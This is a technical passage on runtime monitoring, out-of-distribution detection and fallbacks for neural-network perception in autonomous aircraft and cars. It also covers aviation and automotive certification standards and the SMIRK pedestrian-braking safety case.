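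To test the architecture, Cofer's team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and ran at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team illustrates individual runs but gives no rates of missed or needless interventions, so the results show that the design can work but provide no figures for a hazard budget.

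The aircraft may still need the network even if conventional instruments can check its position, because the check can be cruder than the estimate used for steering. It only has to reveal when the aircraft is dangerously far from the line. Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. A runway's painted line and surveyed position make the aircraft's position simple to check, but nobody has a comparably simple way to check whether a network has found every pedestrian in a street.

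The team generated the selection and command software from formal specifications, with a proof that it meets them. The proof covers the switching logic, not the accuracy of the sensors. Torens and colleagues also note that the published work gives little detail on how the system checks the vision monitor's images. Glare or a dirty lens could affect both that monitor and the network at the same time. Boeing (2025) has since tested automatic taxiing from digital instructions, as a step towards trials in a more complex airport environment.

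### Planning so that a fallback stays within reach

Chow's character reader could decline to answer, but a moving robot always has to do something. Sinha and colleagues made this point in their 2022 paper and concluded that engineers should judge how an unfamiliar input affects the whole robot. If a delivery drone overlooks an unfamiliar bird in the distance, probably nothing happens, but overlooking a nearby tree could cause a crash. The drone could land as a fallback, but with poor vision it might land on a busy road. A household robot arm has an easier choice because it can leave an unfamiliar object alone. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that robots can reduce the need for fallbacks by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where they have little data.

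A later method ensures that the drone always has somewhere safe to go. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, built it on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. Their controller makes two plans at every step:

1. The normal plan pursues the task using the network's estimates.
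2. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the network. It must reach a "recovery set", where the robot can stay safe without the network, such as on the ground in a field.
3. The fallback plan must succeed for every disturbance and every perception error up to chosen limits.
4. Both plans must begin with the same command, so the robot can still follow the rest of the fallback plan after taking a normal step.
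5. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the last fallback plan it made before the alarm.

If no fallback plan meets these conditions, the robot has to change its normal behaviour. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road it must not land on. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan for reaching the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road.

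The method depends on choosing a limit for normal perception errors. A generous limit makes the robot move more cautiously all the time, while a tight one triggers the fallback more often.

The researchers also simulated a taxiing aircraft. They trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and then exposed it to night, rain and snow. The detector used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score, as in Richter and Roy's robot, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They counted the network's estimate as faulty if it was off by more than 7 degrees for heading error or more than 1.3 m for cross-track error.

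The conformal detectors described earlier limit false alarms. This one limits misses, because its calibration data include failures. From each calibration run that contained a fault, the researchers took the detector's score at the moment the fault first appeared. With n such runs, the guarantee is

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is a chosen risk and TV measures how much the faults in service differ from those in calibration. TV is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the developers collect the data with the same controller, using the true position to trigger the fallback. Each run contributes only one score, so the similarity of neighbouring video frames doesn't invalidate the calculation, though the runs themselves must be independent.

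A total risk of 5% requires more than 19 calibration faults. The earlier hazard budget example allowed a miss probability of 0.4%, which would require more than 249 faults.

The team calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at risk levels as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in a fallback would otherwise have failed, and the others didn't need to be stopped.

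These are strong results for conditions that developers can anticipate and stage. They don't cover kinds of failure that were absent from the calibration runs, and the guarantee applies per run, not per hour of operation. The alarm must also come no later than the first excessive error. A detector that needs 0.66 seconds to accumulate evidence, like the fastest of Cai and Koutsoukos's versions, would be too late unless the fallback plan allowed for the delay. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

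### Stopping, handing over or carrying on

Stopping suits ground vehicles because a stationary vehicle no longer needs to perceive the road to steer. Hobbs and colleagues note that aircraft able to take off vertically can also come to rest somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and may need to follow a safe circular path instead. Even for a car, emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway, as Ferreira and colleagues point out.

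An aeroplane approaching a runway would stall if it slowed down too much. Its usual fallback is a go-around, in which it abandons the landing and climbs away. Suppose detection, the decision and the engines' response together take eight seconds. An aeroplane that keeps descending at 3.7 m/s during that time will lose about 30 m before it starts to climb, so an alarm at 20 m would come too late to prevent it from touching the ground. After a successful go-around the aeroplane still has to land, perhaps in the same fog, so the system also needs another way to guide it or another place to land.

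Torens and colleagues tested this kind of fallback using a drone in place of an air taxi. A network checked the landing site for people, and if it found any, the aircraft aborted the landing and could divert to another site. The operating limits allowed the aircraft to fly from 0 to 100 m above the ground, but the network's operational design domain (ODD) covered only 20 to 50 m. The system therefore has to determine whether the site is clear before descending below 20 m, or rely on something else for the rest of the landing. A real air taxi would also need enough energy in reserve to reach the second site.

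Handing over to a person uses human judgement, but the person needs time to understand the situation. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. In the braking example with 100 m available, a driver would have 1.2 seconds after the alarm to start braking, which is probably too little for someone looking away from the road, as the operator in Tempe was. A handover is more reasonable when the danger develops slowly, but the system still needs an automatic fallback in case nobody responds.

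The third option is to keep operating in a degraded mode, with lower speed, fewer functions or different sensors. Torens and colleagues describe another centreline-tracking system, by He, Schumann and others, that switches to a different network or a conventional controller when its monitor detects poor performance. Ferreira and colleagues list other methods, such as removing haze from an image, using a backup sensor, or labelling an object "vehicle" when the network can't tell a car from a truck. These methods keep the system useful, but many address only one kind of problem: removing haze won't help the network recognise a mattress. A replacement network may also fail on the same input.

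A system can use these responses in sequence. It might slow down at the first sign of trouble, ask a person for help if there is time, and stop if the problem continues. The timing condition still applies to stopping, so the system must not spend so long on the milder responses that it can no longer stop.

### When a false alarm is dangerous

A false alarm is harmless if the fallback it triggers is harmless. A taxiing aircraft that slows down for ten seconds loses little time, but a car that brakes hard in front of a lorry may cause a crash.

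Chow's rule for declining to answer can be adapted to this choice. Let q be the probability that the controller is really failing when the alarm sounds, c the probability that such a failure would cause a crash, and b the probability that the fallback itself would cause one. If the crashes are equally severe, falling back is safer when

q × c > b

Suppose one failure in ten would cause a crash (c = 0.1). On an empty road, where braking causes a crash one time in 1,000, the car should brake if more than 1% of alarms are genuine. With a lorry close behind, braking might cause a crash one time in 20, and the car should brake only if more than half the alarms are genuine. In the runway test, the network was wrong on 21% of the images that the OOD monitor rejected. If 21% of the car's alarms were genuine, it should brake on the empty road but not in front of the lorry.

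The best response to the same alarm can therefore change from one moment to the next, and a fixed rule such as "brake on every alarm" doesn't account for this. Developers can lower b by choosing a gentler fallback, such as slowing gradually while there is still room. They can also raise q by using a monitor that predicts safety violations, as Lin and colleagues do. For an aircraft on approach, b includes the risks of the go-around and the second landing attempt, so a detector that rejects many good images could make the flight more dangerous even if it never missed a failure.

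## What do certification rules and standards ask for?

An aircraft maker has to convince a certification authority that a network, its detector and its fallback are safe enough to fly. The standard that authorities normally use for airborne software assumes that people specified and wrote the software's behaviour. Authorities and industry committees have been working on additions since about 2019. Several of their texts deal with unfamiliar inputs, but most are still guidance or drafts.

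### Why a trained model does not fit DO-178C

DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, succeeded DO-178B, the standard that caused difficulty for NASA's F-15 project. It relies on tracing. Engineers derive software requirements from the aircraft's requirements, write code for each one and test the code against it, so a reviewer can pick any line of code and find the requirement it serves.

The amount of evidence required depends on the software's development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A (could contribute to a catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. The limit is one in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and one in 100,000 for a "major" one. The earlier hazard budget of one hazard in 100,000 hours would therefore suit a function whose failures are no worse than major, which usually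 has DAL C.

Developers also measure how much of the code their tests run. Suppose a program warns the pilot if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 150 m. At DAL A, tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: gear up at 100 m, gear down at 100 m, and gear up at 200 m. If part of the code never runs during testing, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement.

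In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why this check reveals little about a neural network. Every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A photograph of an empty runway exercises the same code as one of a runway with another aircraft on it.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts source code that engineers can trace to functional requirements with a model whose detailed design a machine generates. Engineers can link the requirement "find the runway" to a training dataset, but not to one weight among millions. DO-178C still suits the ordinary code that multiplies the weights, but it provides no way to judge whether the weights are right.

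### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software using neural networks, first studied this problem together from July 2019 to March 2020, using a landing guidance system as their example. Their study developed the idea of learning assurance, which moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the data and the training process. EASA's later definition requires the developer to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the finished component meets its requirements, generalises to new data and withstands disturbances.

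Conventional development follows a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. The joint study added a second V for learning, which makes a W:

1. Developers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the data and the model.
2. They collect, label and divide the data.
3. They choose the type of model, the error measures and the training method.
4. They train the model and evaluate it on test data.
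5. They transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as it did.
6. They verify independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly.

The transfer in step 5 can also affect detectors. If the aircraft's computer rounds numbers more coarsely than the development computer, a detector's scores may shift. A threshold chosen before the transfer would then give a different false-alarm rate.

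A second study, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that looks for other aircraft in camera images. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report its results. They express what learning assurance can promise as a limit on the average error:

E[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in + ε

Here f(x) is the true answer for the input x, f̂(x) is the network's answer, and m measures the error. E_in is the average error during development, and ε, which shrinks as the dataset grows, is an allowance for unseen data. Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of 10,000 independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality gives an ε of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true error rate is probably below 3.2%.

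The limit holds only if the development data and the inputs in service are independent draws from the same distribution. Cima and colleagues therefore call checking the inputs' distribution "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". This is the same argument that leads from test results to the need for a detector, but here it appears in a study that a regulator helped write. According to its disclaimer, the study creates no expectations about future certification.

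A network with a low average error rate can also perform badly on some images. For example, an error rate of 1% on 95% of images and 21% on the other 5% averages 2%. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error separately for different operating conditions.

### What an input check can establish

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each image to a few properties, such as brightness, contrast and entropy, and comparing the distributions of those properties. If brightness is distributed differently in service than in training, the images in service can't have come from the training distribution. A match is much weaker evidence that they did, since an airship might fill part of an image without making any of these properties unusual.

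They also warn against treating a corrected image as familiar. Software can brighten a dark photograph until it passes the brightness check, but the photograph may still contain less detail than one taken in good light.

Cima and colleagues disagree with the common argument for run-time assurance that a trusted monitor allows the network itself to have a low assurance level, because recognising danger may be as difficult as the network's own task. A monitor that must notice every aircraft the network overlooks would need to be at least as good at finding aircraft. Even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that the system detects its failures, not that it does its job. They conclude that the network, the software that tracks objects between images, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor should jointly have a high assurance level, and that an arrangement like that in ASTM F3269 should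 not lower it.

Daedalean had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it makes evidence about the network itself more valuable. But the proposal by Cima and colleagues would also require much stronger evidence for a detector like the one in the taxiing aircraft built by Cofer's team, where the autoencoder that checked for unfamiliar images was not a trusted component. Because an autoencoder is itself a trained model, it would presumably need its own learning assurance.

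A brightness check is ordinary code and fits DO-178C, so developers have a reason to prefer simple detectors. But in the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the simple detector, which measured properties like brightness, was hardly better than chance at identifying the network's errors on ordinary images. The detector that is easiest to certify may therefore do little good.

### EASA's objectives for monitoring inputs

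EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work as part of a team with one. The objectives for monitoring are in the chapter on explainability:

- Under EXP-04, the system should indicate how confident it is in the model's output.
- Under EXP-05, it should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".
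- Under EXP-06, it should be able to monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits.
- Under EXP-07, it should be able to monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level.
- Under EXP-08, the results of this monitoring should be among the data that the system records.

EXP-05 comes closest to a requirement for OOD detection, because the word "distribution" makes it more than a check of the written limits. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reads it this way. It summarises the guidance as "mandatory supervision" of the operating conditions, with a check that these match the training distribution. "Mandatory" is stronger than EASA's wording, which is that the applicant "should" design the system with this ability.

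Checking range is different from checking distribution. For example, Torens and colleagues tested a landing-site network whose ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m. The illustrative figures below show how its error rate might depend on height.

| Height | Error rate | Share of test images | Share of images in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 1% | one third | 10% |
| 30–40 m | 3% | one third | 10% |
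| 40–50 m | 8% | one third | 80% |

The average error rate is 4% in the tests and 6.8% in service, although every image is within the permitted range. A guarantee about average error can fail when the mix of inputs changes. The training data may also lack some combinations of parameter values. For example, it may include images taken at a height of 45 m and images taken under a low sun, but no image with both.

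A system needs many images to notice a change in the mix of images, whereas an OOD detector can judge each image separately. Developers might offer either method to meet EXP-05, and the objective doesn't specify which one EASA would accept. The paper describes an anticipated means of compliance (a method that EASA expects to accept) for EXP-07 but not for EXP-05.

EXP-05 also sets no limit on misses or false alarms and does not specify a response to an alarm. A detector that missed half of all dangerous inputs would still give the system some ability to monitor them. Developers would have to take the permitted miss rate from the system's safety assessment, as in a hazard budget.

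EXP-06 raises another difficulty because the system has no correct answers in flight to compare its outputs with. It can probably check only whether the outputs are plausible. For example, it might compare the runway's apparent position with a position from GPS.

These objectives are in the explainability chapter because they also have other uses. EASA notes that the monitoring may help explain the system to its users, and the recordings help investigators after an accident. Issue 02 also describes how the manufacturer should use data from daily operations to assess safety over time, for example by detecting that the distribution of inputs has drifted from the original assumptions about the ODD. This slower check can reveal that a fleet now flies in hazier air than the training data showed, but it can't protect the first aircraft that encounters the haze.

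### Showing that the data cover the domain

Monitoring the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) is useful only if the model works inside it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes two further EASA objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, which require developers to show that their data represent the ODD and that verification covers all of it. EASA suggests splitting each parameter's range into intervals, which divides the ODD into multidimensional boxes. It then suggests checking the amount of data and the model's stability in each box.

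As with density estimates, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With ten parameters and five intervals for each, 100 images per box would mean almost a billion images. Some combinations are impossible or irrelevant, but a developer has to justify leaving them out. Wherever a box is empty, an input can be inside the written ODD and still be unlike the training data. A detector that compares inputs with that data can catch such an input, but a check of the written limits can't.

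EASA also gives developers little help in writing the ODD, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Developers have to turn assumptions about how the whole aircraft operates into limits for the component, then turn those into limits for each network inside it. If they leave out a relevant condition at any stage, EXP-05's range check won't cover it.

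EASA managed a two-year research project on learning assurance called MLEAP, which it says was meant to find concrete means of compliance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project. They studied how well models generalise, how complete and representative datasets are, and how robust models are to disturbances.

### How guidance becomes binding in Europe

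Issue 02 isn't law, and according to its foreword it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Its objectives can still become compulsory for a particular manufacturer. When an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing specifications don't cover, EASA can write a special condition for that project, and the applicant must comply with it. EASA reports that it has already used its concept papers for such conditions.

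According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA initially accepts only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and it excludes components with DAL A or B. These limits would rule out a network that guided an airliner to the ground in fog with nothing to correct it, because it could contribute to a catastrophe. EASA also does not lower the assurance level just because a trained model is a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

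In November 2025 EASA proposed general rules in NPA 2025-07. EASA's summary describes them as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Detailed specifications are soft law, which the agency adopts itself and which doesn't have the force of an EU regulation. The proposal is part of rulemaking task RMT.0742, whose terms of reference list an unusually wide range of affected organisations, including aircraft designers, drone makers, air traffic controllers, airports and training schools.

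The proposal was not yet final in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Public comments had closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses. The proposed standards cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply these general standards to particular areas of aviation.

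### Reinforcement learning and flights without a pilot

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which the agency calls "advanced automation" (EASA, 2026). In symbolic AI, a program reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. At Level 3, the person responsible may be at a remote site or not present at all.

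Reinforcement learning and Level 3 both complicate input monitoring. In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking system, the network that estimates distance learned from a fixed set of images, so a detector can compare new images with that set. The model that sets the braking force learned by trial and error, so the situations it met changed as its braking improved. Its early training probably included many crashes, so a crash could count as familiar. Developers would have to decide which part of the training defines "in-distribution", perhaps using only situations that the finished controller reached and handled well.

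At Level 1, a system can respond to an unfamiliar image by warning the pilot, who is already making the decisions. If nobody is on board or watching, an alarm has to trigger an automatic fallback. The safety argument then depends more on the detector and the fallback, and a person is less likely to notice when the detector misses an unfamiliar image.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants, such as what the limits are of the intended operating domain, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect and manage data drift and unexpected behaviour. These are sensible for opening a discussion, but they don't define an acceptable answer.

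### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap is a strategy, not a set of requirements, and none of its seven principles concerns detecting unfamiliar inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's approach "bottom-up", because it starts with individual projects and will generalise from them later, and EASA's "top-down", because it writes general guidance before approving applications.

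The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and will consider learned AI first. This principle affects what a detector has to do. A fixed model has a fixed training distribution, so developers can calibrate a detector once and keep it. When a network adapts in service, as one did during the F-15's flights, the data that count as familiar keep changing.

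The FAA's other principles are to work within the existing aviation system, start with low-risk uses and expand gradually, and rely on industry standards. The agency also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because designers and developers must remain accountable for what the AI does.

The main example is a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. The tool has DAL D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in an "issue paper" on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

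An agreement of this kind sets requirements for one applicant, and later applicants can learn from it. But this tool is an easy case for input monitoring. It presumably uses flight data such as weight and altitude, whose ranges ordinary code can check, and a pilot who gets a bad recommendation either rejects it or follows it and wastes fuel. The agreement therefore offers little guidance on how the FAA would judge a detector for camera images.

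### The joint industry standard

A joint committee set up by SAE International and EUROCAE in 2019 is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The August 2025 draft was similar in scope to EASA's early limits. It covered models for aircraft and air traffic management that are trained on labelled examples, don't change in service, and are used at DAL C or below.

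Under that scope, the standard could cover the perception network in a system like the braking example but not the controller that learned by trial and error. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The draft treats the model, its data processing and the hardware or software that runs them as one "machine learning constituent". Above this level, engineers can keep using the existing standards for aircraft systems. One of the committee's two chairs is Fateh Kaakai, who distinguished a component's ODD from its model's ODD in the 2023 paper with Adibhatla and others.

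According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This makes sense administratively because an authority has to approve or reject a product. But a model's test results hold only under certain conditions, so a detector, a pilot or a restriction on where the aircraft may fly has to check or enforce those conditions in service.

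The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee next meets on 7 December. Until the committee publishes the standard and the authorities recognise it, applicants can use the draft as a guide but can't rely on it for approval.

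### Unknown hazards on the road

Car makers follow a different set of standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't see well enough or the designers overlooked a situation. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
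|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers have to show that the remaining risk from areas 2 and 3 is acceptably low. If the car would drive into a mattress lying in the lane and nobody has considered that scenario, the scenario is in area 3. It moves to area 2 if a test driver encounters it, and then to area 1 if the developers improve the system so that the car stops.

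Developers can't test the scenarios in area 3 by working through a list, so they search for them with long test drives, randomly varied simulations and analyses of the system's weaknesses, and they keep collecting reports after the car goes on sale. They also set a target for the remaining risk, but as with the hazard budget, showing that the risk is low by driving alone can take hundreds of thousands of hours.

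In this standard, "unknown" means unknown to the developers, not outside the training distribution. Developers may know that it snows but have no training images of snow. Snow is then a known scenario that produces OOD inputs, and a detector may warn of it. The training data may also contain a pattern of shadows that leads to errors nobody has noticed. That scenario is unknown, but its inputs are in-distribution, so a detector probably won't warn of it.

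ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and lets developers choose how to achieve that. In service, an OOD detector can help by triggering a fallback that makes an unknown scenario less dangerous. During development, it can select recordings for people to examine. A thousand hours of driving recorded at ten images a second produces 36 million images, and a detector that flags 0.1% of them leaves 36,000 to examine. Developers who examined only the flagged images would still overlook the shadows.

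ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the whole life of a trained component, from safety requirements and datasets to testing and monitoring on the road. It treats a difference between the training data and the inputs in service as a possible cause of unsafe output. OOD detection is one measure developers can choose in response, and others include better data or a redundant component. Developers who leave out OOD detection need other evidence that the risk is acceptable.

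UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is based on the safety case. It lists topics that the developer's argument must cover, including many that are easily forgotten, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. The developer must define the ODD and argue that the vehicle will remain acceptably safe if it leaves the ODD, even unexpectedly. For example, a car with an ODD of dry roads must be able to recognise sudden rain and respond safely. The argument must also address gaps in the training data and surprises that nobody has identified. Once the vehicle is in service, developers track measurements that would show whether the argument's assumptions have failed.

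All three road standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A manufacturer may still have good reason to follow them, since after a crash a court could ask why it ignored accepted industry practice.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and came into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its duties apply later. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The high-risk level includes safety components in transport infrastructure and in products, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

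Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article also covers deliberate attacks, such as inputs designed to make a model fail.

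Article 15 doesn't mention OOD detection or the training distribution. The closest wording is in recital 75, part of the Act's introductory text, which gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it encounters certain anomalies or operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". A detector with a fallback fits this description. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties themselves, so a developer could meet Article 15 in another way.

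The Act affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108. This article amends EU aviation law so that when the Commission makes aviation rules about AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, including those in Article 15, "shall be taken into account". Most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft that already come under EU aviation law. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is the agency's first attempt to turn the Section 2 requirements into specifications for aviation. Articles 107 and 109 make similar changes to the law on approving road vehicles.

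The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Article 15 still will not apply directly to aircraft or cars after those dates, because they depend on the rules for their own sectors.

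The table gives each text's legal status in December 2026 and shows whether the text names OOD detection, ODD monitoring or only the result developers must achieve.

| Instrument | Legal status | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance; binding on a project through a special condition | ODD monitoring, including the distribution of inputs |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Wording not final |
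| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed soft law | Wording not final |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | None of these; general principles |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Wording not final |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Result |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, provisional specification | OOD detection, as one possible measure |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | ODD monitoring, as part of a safety case |
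| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; high-risk duties postponed, and indirect for aircraft and cars | Result |

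## How does a detector become evidence in a safety case?

A detector's good test results support a safety case only if developers also show which hazard it reduces, how well it must work, and why the tests represent the conditions in which it will be used. Haider and colleagues propose five steps: define the operational design domain (ODD), work out how unfamiliar events could arise in the task, design a detector for those events, set its threshold, and choose a fallback. The safety argument then has to justify each step. SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, is a good example because its developers published the whole argument, the code, and 185 GB of test and training data.

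### From a hazard to a threshold

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, for scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with an argument based on that stage's evidence. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. This assumes that the requirements are right, and the hazard analysis has to support that assumption.

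The hazard analysis rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than braking for a "ghost", an object that isn't there. However, the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing when the car brakes hard for a ghost. The table traces the ghost-braking hazard to the detector and its tests.

| Step | In SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian |
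| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirement | Reject false positives that don't resemble the training data |
| Measurable limit | False positives in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m |
| Detector | An autoencoder with a threshold on its reconstruction error |
| Tests | Images of unfamiliar shapes, then simulated drives toward them |
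| Argument | The results show that the component meets its limits within the ODD |

When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, the autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then check that the detection is physically plausible (for example, that the pedestrian is not in midair), and the car brakes only if the detection passes every check.

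An alarm from this detector therefore stops the car from braking. In most of the systems described so far, an alarm makes the machine more cautious and a false alarm reduces availability. In SMIRK, a false alarm on a real person causes the other hazard, a missed pedestrian. The driver is the fallback, and the design also assumes that the car has other systems for large animals and other obstacles.

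The autoencoder compresses the image by about 97%, and its score is the mean squared reconstruction error. The team first gave it whole camera images, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object on the road hardly changed the score. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the network's bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

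The SMIRK team set the threshold at 0.004, at which the detector rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers, all of them cylinders. At close range, the scores of cylinders and pedestrians overlapped, probably because few training images showed people nearby, so the team switched the detector off for objects less than 10 m away. They also adopted the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under which SMIRK ignores a rejected object from then on, so one mistaken rejection of a pedestrian is enough to prevent braking for that person.

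### What SMIRK's tests found

The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures and five basic shapes. The team used three figures and the cylinder for development, and two more figures with the sphere and the cone for internal tests. They kept the last three figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker), the cube and the pyramid for verification, which engineers who had not helped to develop the model carried out. These are the verification results:

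| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced twice the permitted rate of false positives, so the component needed the detector to meet its requirements. With the detector, the component rejected every cube and pyramid. The remaining false positives were detections of real people with poorly fitting bounding boxes, and braking for those people would have been right.

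Within 80 m, the detector removed 307 false positives but also rejected real people, adding 2,762 missed pedestrians, or nine for every false positive removed. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met every requirement, but they give two values for the last limit. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of five-image runs, while the results table allows up to 3%. With the detector, the component meets only the 3% limit.

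The added misses were also concentrated on one figure, the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 and for all of the results for men. Each figure appeared in the same set of scenarios, so the component missed the worker in roughly 8% to 9% of images within 50 m. That is more than the 7% allowed overall, and another requirement is that SMIRK recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The worker was inside the ODD but presumably looked unlike the three people in the training data, so the detector worked as designed but made the system worse at recognising a pedestrian.

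In simulated drives, the problem caused no collisions. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all of the original 25, including four with the worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape in any of the 26 drives with shapes, but this shows with 95% confidence only that such ghost braking happens in fewer than about 11% of these encounters.

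Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The simulated world contains only scripted objects, so the objects that SMIRK must reject are far less varied than those on a real road. All the shapes had the same simplified radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Why the requirement needs numbers

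Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write a detector's requirement as a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to design for or test. The requirement must include both rates because moving the detector's threshold improves one and worsens the other.

SMIRK's requirement to reject unfamiliar false positives contains no numbers, but its limits for the whole component imply some. In the internal tests:

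1. The network alone produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images within 80 m. The 0.1% limit allows 105, so the detector must remove at least 339 of them, or 76%.
2. The network missed pedestrians in 0.28% of images within 50 m. The limit is 7%, so the detector may add at most 6.7 percentage points.

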